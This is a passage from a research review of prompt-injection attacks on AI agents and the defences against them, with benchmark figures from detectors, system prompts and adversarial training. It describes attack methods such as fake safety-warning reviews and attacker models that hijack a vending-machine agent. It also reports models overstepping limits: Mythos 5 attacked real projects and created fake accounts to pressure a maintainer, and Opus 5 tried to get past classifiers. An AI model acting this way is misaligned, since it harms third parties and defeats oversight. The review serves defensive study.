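Neither method made the models noticeably worse at answering questions about clean documents. Llama 3's accuracy was 77.8% without a filter, 78.0% with the first method and 77.8% with the second. But the answers to trivia questions are rarely in sentences that sound like commands, while the main point of a business message is often to tell the reader to do something. If a filter deleted a supplier's request for payment by Friday, the summary would omit it and the bookkeeper could miss the payment.

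All these figures also come from static tests, so they don't show how a detector would fare against an attacker who studied it.

### Steering an agent without a command

An instruction detector has nothing to find in an attack that contains no instructions. Zendel and colleagues studied fake customer reviews that claim a competitor is dangerous and recommend the attacker's business. The reviews never address the agent. They rely on its tendency to keep its user away from harm, which leads it to rule out the honest businesses.

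The researchers wrote 500 requests for recommendations in ten kinds of travel service, such as diving centres and taxi drivers. For each kind, they gave the models a page of reviews, a quarter of which promoted a fictitious company. Without the planted reviews, models chose that company 0.7% of the time. Planted reviews with false safety warnings raised this to 60.4%, close to the 66.0% for ordinary injected commands. Reviews that accused the competitors of unethical conduct reached only 8.2%, and reviews that only praised the company reached 6.8%, so the danger described in the warnings evidently made the difference.

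Two commercial detectors stopped the commands much more often than the false warnings. Protect AI's detector let through 54% of the commands and all of the false warnings, while Lakera Guard let through 16% of the commands and 78% of the false warnings. Zendel and colleagues multiplied these shares by each attack's success rate without a detector to estimate how often it would work in a protected system. With Lakera Guard, they estimated that commands would work 10.6% of the time and false warnings 47.1%. They hadn't adjusted the reviews to get past either detector.

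In a wider comparison of six models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite followed the false warnings 86.5% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them 22.5% of the time. In a small test with 20 attempts per attack, the attack also worked on agents in real products. Microsoft's Edge browser with Copilot chose the attacker's company every time after reading false warnings and 20% of the time after reading commands. Perplexity's Comet browser chose it 60% of the time after reading warnings and never after reading commands.

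Some businesses really are dangerous, so a detector that flagged every alarming review would also flag true warnings. Zendel and colleagues instead told the agent to look for independent support before rejecting a business on safety grounds, and to distrust warnings that were similar in wording or timing. In tests on three models, these instructions reduced the attack success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. The models still mentioned the supposed danger in 98.4% of their answers, so the instructions worked by changing how the models acted on the claim.

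Under this rule, an honest warning from a single customer also has to wait for confirmation. Zendel and colleagues didn't measure this drawback, and they didn't test an attacker who knows the rule and posts differently worded warnings from many accounts. Their result does show that an agent can be made safer by requiring more evidence before it acts, even if it gets no better at spotting fakes.

### Whether recognition changes what a model does

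Better detection protects an agent only if it leads to a protective action. A guardrail can block a document as soon as it detects a hostile instruction. If the agent has to notice the danger itself, it also has to act on what it notices, and there is evidence that models sometimes don't.

In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI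 found no real-world harm.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute examined why the model had done this. The technical report on the same work, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulations that recreated the test. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results.

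The evaluators set the task, and the model itself came up with the attack as a way to complete it. Nobody had planted instructions in the material it read, so this was not a test of prompt injection. The case is relevant here because it shows that a model's answer to a direct question can be a poor guide to its behaviour during a task. One reason may be that the model drew different conclusions in the two settings. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, during the task, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation.

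Studies of injected text have found the same mismatch. Zhu and colleagues searched the reasoning of one banking agent, which used the model Qwen2.5 14B, for words such as "suspicious" and "should not". Such words appeared in 6.2% of the cases in which the agent followed the injection. In 66.1% of cases, it complied without any sign of hesitation. A keyword search is a crude measure, and an agent may recognise an attack without writing anything about it. Still, in most of these failures, the model does not seem to have recognised the danger.

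*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a defence that monitors an agent's internal state for signs of injected text. When it finds them, it inserts a passage about the risk at the start of the agent's reasoning. In 108 of 4,260 runs, the agent received this passage and still did something unsafe. A recurring pattern in these 108 runs was that the agent correctly identified, in its reasoning, the tool output as untrusted and the extra task as unrelated to the user's request, but then made the harmful tool call.

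It can be just as hard to tell why an agent resisted an instruction. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that explicitly reject an instruction from agents that pass over it because it doesn't fit what they are doing. In one example, an agent finished its task without following or mentioning the injected instruction. The paper describes this as consistent with a rejection learned in safety training, but it is equally consistent with the other explanation.

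Experiments on models' internal states help explain how a model can recognise a hostile instruction and still follow it. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), researchers gave models the role of a customer service agent and put attacks in the user's messages. A classifier could detect attacks from the early layers of Qwen3 4B, but changing the internal state in those layers almost never altered whether the model complied. Such changes only began to have an effect around layer 19 and had the most effect at layer 24. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found the same order in controlled tests of how Qwen models choose tools. The internal state indicated whether a text was an instruction or data before edits to that state could strongly change which tool the model chose. So a model can contain the information needed to detect an attack without that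 information yet having much influence on its behaviour.

Jia and colleagues measured how much of an agent's decision is already fixed when it has read the injected text. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time over many tasks. It might always succeed on half the tasks and never on the others, or it might have an even chance on each. The overall success rate is the same, but in the first case the task settles the outcome, and in the second it depends on what the agent happens to write next. If p(s) is the chance that the agent complies in situation s, and ȳ is the overall rate of compliance, the share of the variation that is settled at the moment of reading is

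V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ).

V is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. For Qwen3 8B, V was 0.91 when the model acted without writing out its reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. Reasoning gave the model a chance to change its action. It made attacks less successful against Qwen3 models but more successful against Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Llama 3.1 from Nvidia.

In the same experiment, Jia and colleagues ran an agent with reasoning twice on the same task, and in up to 35% of cases the attack succeeded in one run but not the other. If researchers ask a model once whether a text is hostile and then watch it handle that text once, a mismatch between its answer and its behaviour may therefore be partly due to chance. To find out how often a model acts against its own judgement, they would need to repeat both the question and the task several times for each text.

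## Tests of prompts: what system prompts and warnings change

A few lines in a prompt can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. When Zendel and colleagues told agents to look for independent support before believing a safety warning, planted reviews almost stopped working. Developers like this kind of defence because they don't have to retrain the model or build new software around it. How much it protects agents depends heavily on the model and on whether anyone is trying to defeat it.

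### What each method asks of the model

The simplest method is to put a standing rule in the system prompt. The developer of the bookkeeper's assistant might write that it should send email only when the bookkeeper asks, or that her requests take priority over anything in her mailbox. The model then has to remember the rule throughout a long task and recognize when it applies. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's learned habit of putting the system prompt first can fail by accident or under attack (*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*).

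Developers can give the model a more specific warning that emails, web pages and other tool outputs are untrusted and that it should not follow instructions in them. To comply, the model has to recognise that an instruction came from one of these sources, and tests have found many models unreliable at this. A hostile email can also contradict the warning.

A third method, which some researchers call the sandwich method, has the software repeat the user's task after the retrieved content, so the supplier's email sits between two copies of the bookkeeper's request. This relies on training, in which models often learn to follow the most recent instruction when a user changes their mind. But the email is still in the input, and a request for a summary doesn't forbid anything else, so the model can write the summary and also forward the bank statement.

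Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes how untrusted text looks. For example, the software might put an unusual character between the words of every email and use the system prompt to tell the model to treat text in this form only as material to read. The software can apply the marks reliably, but the model still has to follow that instruction. Unlike ASIDE, spotlighting doesn't require access to the model's internals.

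None of these methods removes the harmful tool call from the outputs that the model can produce.

### Conflicts between harmless rules

Researchers can use harmless instructions to test whether a model keeps to the priority order. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models writing tasks with two incompatible formatting rules. In one case, the system prompt required at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. They combined 100 tasks with six such conflicts and tried each rule in both the system prompt and the user message, which made 1,200 test cases. A program checked which rule each answer followed.

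When the models received only one rule, they followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When they received both, they obeyed the system prompt's rule in between 9.6% of answers (Qwen2.5 7B) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini). The models' existing tendencies often affected their answers more than the priority order did. For example, all six favoured lowercase over capitals when neither rule had priority.

Stronger wording helped somewhat. Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system prompt's rule raised its rate from 47.0% to 63.8% with short prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% with longer, more detailed ones. Labeling the two rules as constraints and stating which one takes priority worked much better, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 20.3% to 76.8%. However, the developer has to know the competing instruction in advance to label it, and can't know what a hostile email will say.

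Noticing a conflict between the system prompt's rule and the user's rule didn't reliably lead models to follow the system prompt either. Llama 3.1 70B remarked on the conflict in 20.3% of its answers, more often than any other model. In those answers, it followed the user's rule 37.7% of the time and the system prompt's rule 30.7% of the time. GPT-4o almost never followed the user's rule after remarking on a conflict, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

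*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also included conflicts with tool outputs. Its 3,538 examples ranged from formatting and translation to guarding a password. The researchers compared each model's scores on the same kinds of task with and without a conflicting instruction. GPT-4o did best of the 13 models, but its average fell from 91.9% to 70.0% when instructions conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 92.3% to 14.0%. In one task, the researchers injected an unrelated question into a tool's output, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.0% to 62.5%, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 79.0% to zero.

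Zhang and colleagues then spelled out the priority order in the system prompt, but this brought no noticeable improvement. Llama 3.1 70B's average rose from 14.0% to 17.1%, but GPT-4o's score on the tool tasks fell from 63.2% to 56.0%.

The models responded more to the tone of an instruction than to its rank. In text-generation tasks, the average score rose from 28.3% to 50.6% when the higher-ranking instruction was worded more strictly, and fell to 10.4% when the conflicting instruction was. Attackers can also word their injected instructions strictly, so developers can't rely on strict wording to make a model follow theirs instead.

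Models also follow rules less reliably when there are many of them, even if none conflict. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of an adventure game and added up to 20 simple rules, each requiring a certain output under a certain condition. The models followed a few rules fairly well, but their success rates fell towards zero as the number grew. The real system prompts they collected contained 5.1 checkable rules on average. A developer who responds to every new attack by adding another rule may therefore make the model less likely to follow the existing ones.

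### Warnings in newer models

The models in those three studies are now obsolete. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of newer models. When the user asked for something the system prompt ruled out, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When an email, web page or other tool output contained an instruction the user hadn't authorised, the models resisted it 69.6% of the time. Some models were much better at one than the other. For example, Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on user requests but 61.2% on tool outputs.

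The researchers ran the tool-output tests with three versions of the system prompt. One had no warning, one briefly told the model to treat tool outputs as untrusted, and one explained prompt injection in detail. The table shows how often models resisted the injected instruction.

| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
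| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.2% | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.6% | 32.4% | 40.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| Average of all 32 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

Warnings helped on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite had almost equally low scores without a warning, but the detailed warning nearly tripled Grok's score and hardly changed Nova's. Developers therefore need to test a warning on the model that will run the agent.

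Most of the injected instructions were harmless, such as a request to answer in another language. Models resisted instructions about wording and format 49.8% of the time, but resisted instructions to disclose information 80.3% of the time. The overall averages therefore probably overstate how often these models would give away a bank statement under the same attacks. When models resisted, they usually still completed the user's task. In a sample of 10,000 such runs, a judge model rated the task fully completed in 79% and substantially completed in another 17%.

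The way an attack presented its instruction also affected how often models resisted it. Without a warning, models resisted the easiest of four presentations 14.8 percentage points more often than the hardest. The detailed warning reduced this gap to 7.9 points, but the gap remained wide for Nova 2 Lite. With that warning, Nova 2 Lite resisted 46.3% of instructions that simply followed the ordinary text and 17.9% of those in the most elaborate form, which also told it to pause its task.

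Zhu and colleagues tested warnings, task repetition and spotlighting on banking agents that ran on three small open models, and found that none of these defences helped overall. Without a defence, attacks on Qwen3 14B succeeded 81.9% of the time. The rate was 83.0% with task repetition, 86.3% with a warning and 88.7% with spotlighting. The other two models followed more than 97% of the injections with or without these defences.

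Zhu and colleagues suggest that such defences may distract the agent. The one-point rise with task repetition could easily be due to chance, but the rise of nearly seven points with spotlighting is less likely to be. These models are small and easy to hijack, so their results are a poor guide to how the best current models would respond.

### Where added instructions help

Prompts are more dependable when they mainly have to specify what the developer wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model without a system prompt to the model on claude.ai, the company's consumer service, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. The model handled 96.34% of harmful requests harmlessly without the prompt and 98.54% with it, a reduction of about 60% in failures. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share in which it behaved appropriately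 throughout rose from 69% to 90%, although both figures have a margin of error of nine points. In conversations about elections, that share was 91% with or without the prompt.

The system prompt may not account for all of the improvement, because Opus 5 always reasons before it answers on claude.ai, whereas the figures without a system prompt combine runs with and without reasoning. Refusals of harmless requests also rose slightly, from 0.09% to 0.47%.

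Some of these instructions addressed faults that Anthropic found before release. Opus 5 sometimes gave too much detail in conversations about self-harm, so the company added instructions to avoid naming methods and to keep answers short where appropriate. It reports that the new prompt meaningfully reduced the problem. The prompt also directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline instead of one that has closed.

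System prompts can also suppress faults that they weren't written to fix. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied unwanted habits that models pick up from their training data. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models made these habits much rarer but didn't eliminate them. The prompts may help by describing the intended behaviour in detail, which could make it easier for the model to respond as intended.

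### Guiding a model and binding one

In these cases, the instructions mostly gave the model useful information, and nobody had planted text to counteract them. Some of Anthropic's simulated users pressed for harmful content, but openly, in their own messages.

A low failure rate gives less protection against an attacker, who can try many phrasings, than against accidents. Suppose a warning reduces the share of phrasings that can hijack the bookkeeper's assistant from 20% to 2%. If instructions reached her mailbox only by accident, the assistant would make a tenth as many mistakes. But an attacker who tried 50 phrasings would still have a 64% chance of at least one success, if each worked or failed independently of the others.

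Two comparisons by Mu and colleagues suggest that a model can get better at following its prompt without getting better at resisting attacks. One of their tests distracts a model with examples of unrelated tasks. Another, TensorTrust, uses attacks from an online game in which people tried to extract a password or get past it. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 81.5% on the distraction test and GPT-4o scored 54.6%, but their TensorTrust scores were almost the same, at 84.7% and 85.6%.

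In another test, Llama 3.1 8B checked its own answers against the system prompt and corrected them. Its score on the distraction test rose from 61.9% to 69.8%, while its TensorTrust score went from 55.5% to 51.5%. The TensorTrust difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that checking made the model more secure.

A prompt can therefore guide a model well without guaranteeing that the model will comply. Even without an attacker, an agent may work around a restriction that blocks its task. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, Opus 5 occasionally tried to get past network restrictions or safety classifiers to finish a user's task.

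### Whether better instruction-following makes prompts stronger

Models have become much better at following instructions, which may make prompts protect agents better with each generation, and some evidence supports this. GPT-5.4 outscored GPT-5.2 by between seven and eight points in both parts of McCauley and colleagues' test. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of harmless conflicts between system prompts and users, found that the system prompt had more influence in larger models of the Gemma 4 family. But some of the study's eight models favoured the user over the system prompt, and for others it made no difference which of the two had given an instruction.

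But a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following injected ones. Yi and colleagues suspected this when they found that more capable models were more vulnerable to the attacks in BIPIA. Mu and colleagues also note that attackers can exploit a strong tendency to follow instructions.

One of their training experiments improved one of the two abilities but weakened the other. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers in which the better answer followed the instructions more closely. Its score on handwritten tests of system prompt rules rose from 47.3% to 72.0%, but its TensorTrust score fell from 55.5% to 46.9%. When they trained the model first on a broader set of examples that included injection attempts, and then on the pairs, it scored 66.9% on the handwritten tests and 78.5% on TensorTrust.

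The hope is therefore reasonable only if models also get better at choosing whose instructions to follow. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 show that a model can do well at both, at least against fixed attacks, but the Llama experiment suggests that choosing whose instructions to follow may need separate training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), an early OpenAI paper on such training, found that it made models much more robust than describing the priority order in the system prompt did. Including that description in the trained model's system prompt sometimes improved the results further.

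## Developers' measurements of trained-in resistance

To teach a model the instruction hierarchy, a developer needs examples in which instructions conflict and the right response is clear. For the bookkeeper's assistant, a developer could run the model on a mailbox of harmless emails and record the steps it takes to write a summary. The developer would then add the request for a bank statement to one email and use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to repeat the recorded steps, ignoring the request.

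Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the altered mailbox. In one response, the assistant only writes the summary, and in the other it also forwards the statement. Training makes the harmless response more likely and the other less likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and receives a score. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use the score

r = U(1 − A),

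where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and A is 1 if the agent carries out the injected task and 0 if it doesn't. An assistant that refuses to open the mailbox scores 0, so the model can't earn a reward by doing nothing. However, an assistant that ignores the stranger's request but leaves the summary unfinished gets the same 0 as one that forwards the statement. The score alone therefore gives the model no hint about which mistake to correct.

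### Automated attackers

All three methods need attacks to train on. People write these slowly, so developers use other models to generate them. In *SecPO* (2026), an attacker model proposes several versions of an injection for each training example. The model being trained responds to each version, and a judge model scores how fully it followed the injection. The attacker then tries to improve on the best version, and after several rounds the model trains on the result. This took 18 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

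Developers can also train the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI followed with a much larger project, described in *GPT‑Red* (2026), in which a model writes an injection, observes how the target responds and tries again.

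OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders learn at the same time. The defenders were varied language models working on simulated tasks. Each simulation specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working, so GPT-Red had to find new ones to earn rewards.

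OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after it has learned from a large body of text. It then had GPT-Red write injections for the training of GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders can't use its attack skills.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker even outside its training scenarios. When OpenAI copied the scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

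Training against GPT-Red made OpenAI's models more resistant to it. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. These attacks reached success rates of 95% or more against GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce the model's ordinary capabilities, and that the company checked whether the model refused too many legitimate requests.

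GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Direct injections come from the user, so this figure doesn't cover instructions in a stranger's email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections resisted in tests with GPT-Red rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. These tests used the same kind of attacker as the training, which makes a good result easier to achieve. On an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The training therefore seems to have helped against other attackers too, but left more weaknesses than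 the GPT-Red results suggest.

### When more attacks teach less

He and colleagues tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often provides better training material. They ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 combinations of a user task and an injected task, and saved every successful attack. Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the combinations and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were much closer, with 1,783 successful attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer.

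They then trained each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and tested the resulting models on 40 new combinations. The tests used one static attack and two adaptive ones, none of which had appeared in training. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack succeeded most often.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
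|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But there were only 40 test cases, so a difference of 2.5 points is a single case, and only the 20-point difference for Qwen3 4B is large. The study therefore shows that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but it doesn't show that they usually make it worse.

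He and colleagues suspected that the attackers were reusing the same strategies. Two injections can share almost no words but use the same idea, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. The researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, and built up a catalogue of each attacker's strategies during training. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each catalogue explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3 4B and 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two of nine rounds, even as PISmith produced more attacks.

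Their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an extra reward when it succeeds with a strategy that isn't yet in the catalogue. It reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77. They trained models on its attacks, using a method that also gives feedback on individual tokens. Adaptive attacks succeeded against these models 0% to 10% of the time, and the models remained nearly as good at ordinary tasks as before.

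He and colleagues call the lack of variety a likely cause of the weaker defences. RL-Hammer and PISmith also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this. OpenAI had noted the same lack of variety in earlier work on automated attackers, which often repeated known strategies. The problem may be smaller for GPT-Red because its opponents kept learning. RL-Hammer and PISmith trained against a model that never changed, so a trick that worked once could keep earning rewards.

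Supervised fine-tuning produced the lowest attack success rates in the table, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most. Without any attack, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of its tasks before this training and about 16% afterwards. Some of its apparent security may have come from abandoning tasks early, since an agent that stops early has fewer chances to do anything harmful. Qwen3 4B's completion rate fell less, from 61.9% to 49.5% or 53.6% with fine-tuning and to 54.6% or 60.8% with reinforcement learning.

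### How results vary within one company

Developers publish most of their injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. The results depend heavily on the environment in which the agent works. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood every attempt in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th. Anthropic's later graphical tests used 14 scenarios, and 78.6% and 57.1% correspond to 11 and 8 of 14, so these figures probably show the share of scenarios that the attacker could break within 200 attempts.

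Anthropic's card for Opus 5, from July 2026, includes 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. The company tested its models without safeguards and then with auto mode, which adds one guardrail that inspects tool results for injected instructions and another that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The table shows results for models that reasoned before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken |
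|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5's 0% therefore measures the model and two guardrails together. Mythos 5 also has 0% with guardrails, although attackers broke more than half of the scenarios when it had none. The combined figure applies to people who use a product with auto mode. For a developer who builds an agent on the model without these guardrails, the relevant figures are those without safeguards, where Opus 5 is still a large improvement on Opus 4.8.

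The ranking of the models changes from one test to another. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. In the July card, attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's newer benchmark had a 2.6% chance of success against Mythos 5, compared with 5.9% against Sonnet 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Opus 5 did best, at 2.0%. In the browser, however, Sonnet 5 did far better than Mythos 5.

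When Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting, attacks succeeded less often in coding (7.03%, versus 17.44% without reasoning) but more often in the browser (31.5% versus 17.8%).

### The same model against a stronger attacker

For its coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trains Shade on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones. For Anthropic's later card on Fable 5.1, Gray Swan also provided a stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows how Opus 5, with reasoning, did in each test.

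| Coding test of Opus 5 | Successful attempts, no detector | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with detector | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July card | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Later card, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Later card, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The stronger attacker succeeded in every scenario, even with the detector on. It had trained on those same 40 scenarios, an advantage few real attackers would have, and Anthropic considers the result a stress test rather than a forecast. But the earlier attacker had the same advantage, so the 0.56% result from July was a poor guide to how Opus 5 would do against the next version of Shade.

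The later tests also differed in that some responses counted as Opus 5's came from the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's products switch to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags a cybersecurity request as dangerous. In the later test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses, which may explain much of the rise from 0.56% to 2.68%. The switch doesn't fully explain the result with the stronger attacker, because that attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

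Fable 5.1's coding result mostly measures Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests in the test with the earlier attacker. In that test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, though none did in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, but again none did in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the classifier had already sent Opus 4.8 the requests that looked most dangerous, so the remaining attacks may have been easier to resist. Users also get the whole system, including the weaker Opus 4.8.

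Gray Swan found that some published results labelled "without thinking" came from tests in which the newer Claude models could reason. The July card listed a 0.39% success rate for attacks on Opus 5 in a graphical interface without reasoning. The later card, which used the correct setting, listed 3.57%.

### Why the figures don't rank companies

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model it replaced, in every injection test that OpenAI ran on both. But if the bookkeeper's firm chose an assistant by comparing the most prominent figures, it would find failure rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra would look 170 times worse than its predecessor.

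The 0.05% is an average over single direct-injection attempts by GPT-Red. The 8.5% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, using indirect injections from a public competition. The 0% comes from ten attempts at each browser scenario, with two guardrails switched on. The three figures wouldn't be comparable even if they were converted to the same number of attempts, because the attacks, tasks and safeguards differ.

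Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a common test, but it changes too. Anthropic's July card used a version with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and the later card used one with 1,804 in 37. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, partly because the attacks differed and perhaps partly because the later test included the fallback to older models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's July comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's card, which used 1,810 attacks.

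Fable 5.1's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% on the 1,804 attacks, and GPT-6 Astra's was 8.5% on the 1,810. The two sets cover the same kinds of task and come from competitions in the same months, so the results are fairly good evidence that Anthropic's system resists these attacks better. The size of the gap is less certain because the safeguards differed. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's general safety classifiers but without its injection detectors, and older models answered in place of Fable 5.1 in 23% of the runs. OpenAI says only that the version of Astra in its test had safeguards enabled.

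The selection of attacks can also favour some models. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models, but competitors had often tailored them to particular ones. Models targeted in a competition therefore tend to do worse on its attacks than other models, so Anthropic now leaves the targeted models out of its comparison. Some bias may remain if attacks on a company's older models also work better on its newer models than on other companies' models.

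Progress is also hard to follow over time because developers drop tests that their models have mastered. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark after several models scored at or near the maximum, and OpenAI dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason. Replacing such tests makes sense, since a test that every model passes can't show which model is better, but it leaves few unbroken series of results.

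### What a result of 0% supports

If attackers break none of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% across all similar scenarios. At that rate, a random sample of 129 would contain no successes about 5% of the time, since 0.977^129 is about 0.05. The 1,290 individual attempts would give a limit of 0.23% if they were independent, but the ten attempts at each scenario face the same task and the same defences.

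This calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. A 0% result on a fixed set of attacks is good evidence only about those attacks and close variants, though repeating the test can reveal a regression in a later version. Anthropic's later browser test, for example, used attacks that testers had developed against Opus 4.7, an older model.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on less than 1% of the attacks from Gray Swan's competition. However, they found that more capable automated attackers could still hijack even the most robust models they tested.

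OpenAI's tests of its "dots" recorded no successful attacks, despite known weaknesses. Dots are agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra and handle email on their own initiative. In each of 100 simulated runs, an agent received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. GPT-Red also failed in 2,638 attempts in which it refined individual emails in response to the agent's behaviour. Emails within a run aren't independent, so it is safer to treat the sample size as 100 runs. Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% of runs.

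Human testers of the same product did find problems with how it handled sensitive disclosures and when it asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' confirmation policy, which resolved the problems in the scenarios it retested. It released dots while still working on other known vulnerabilities because attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user requests or advanced techniques.

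## Attackers who adapt: research attacks and public competitions

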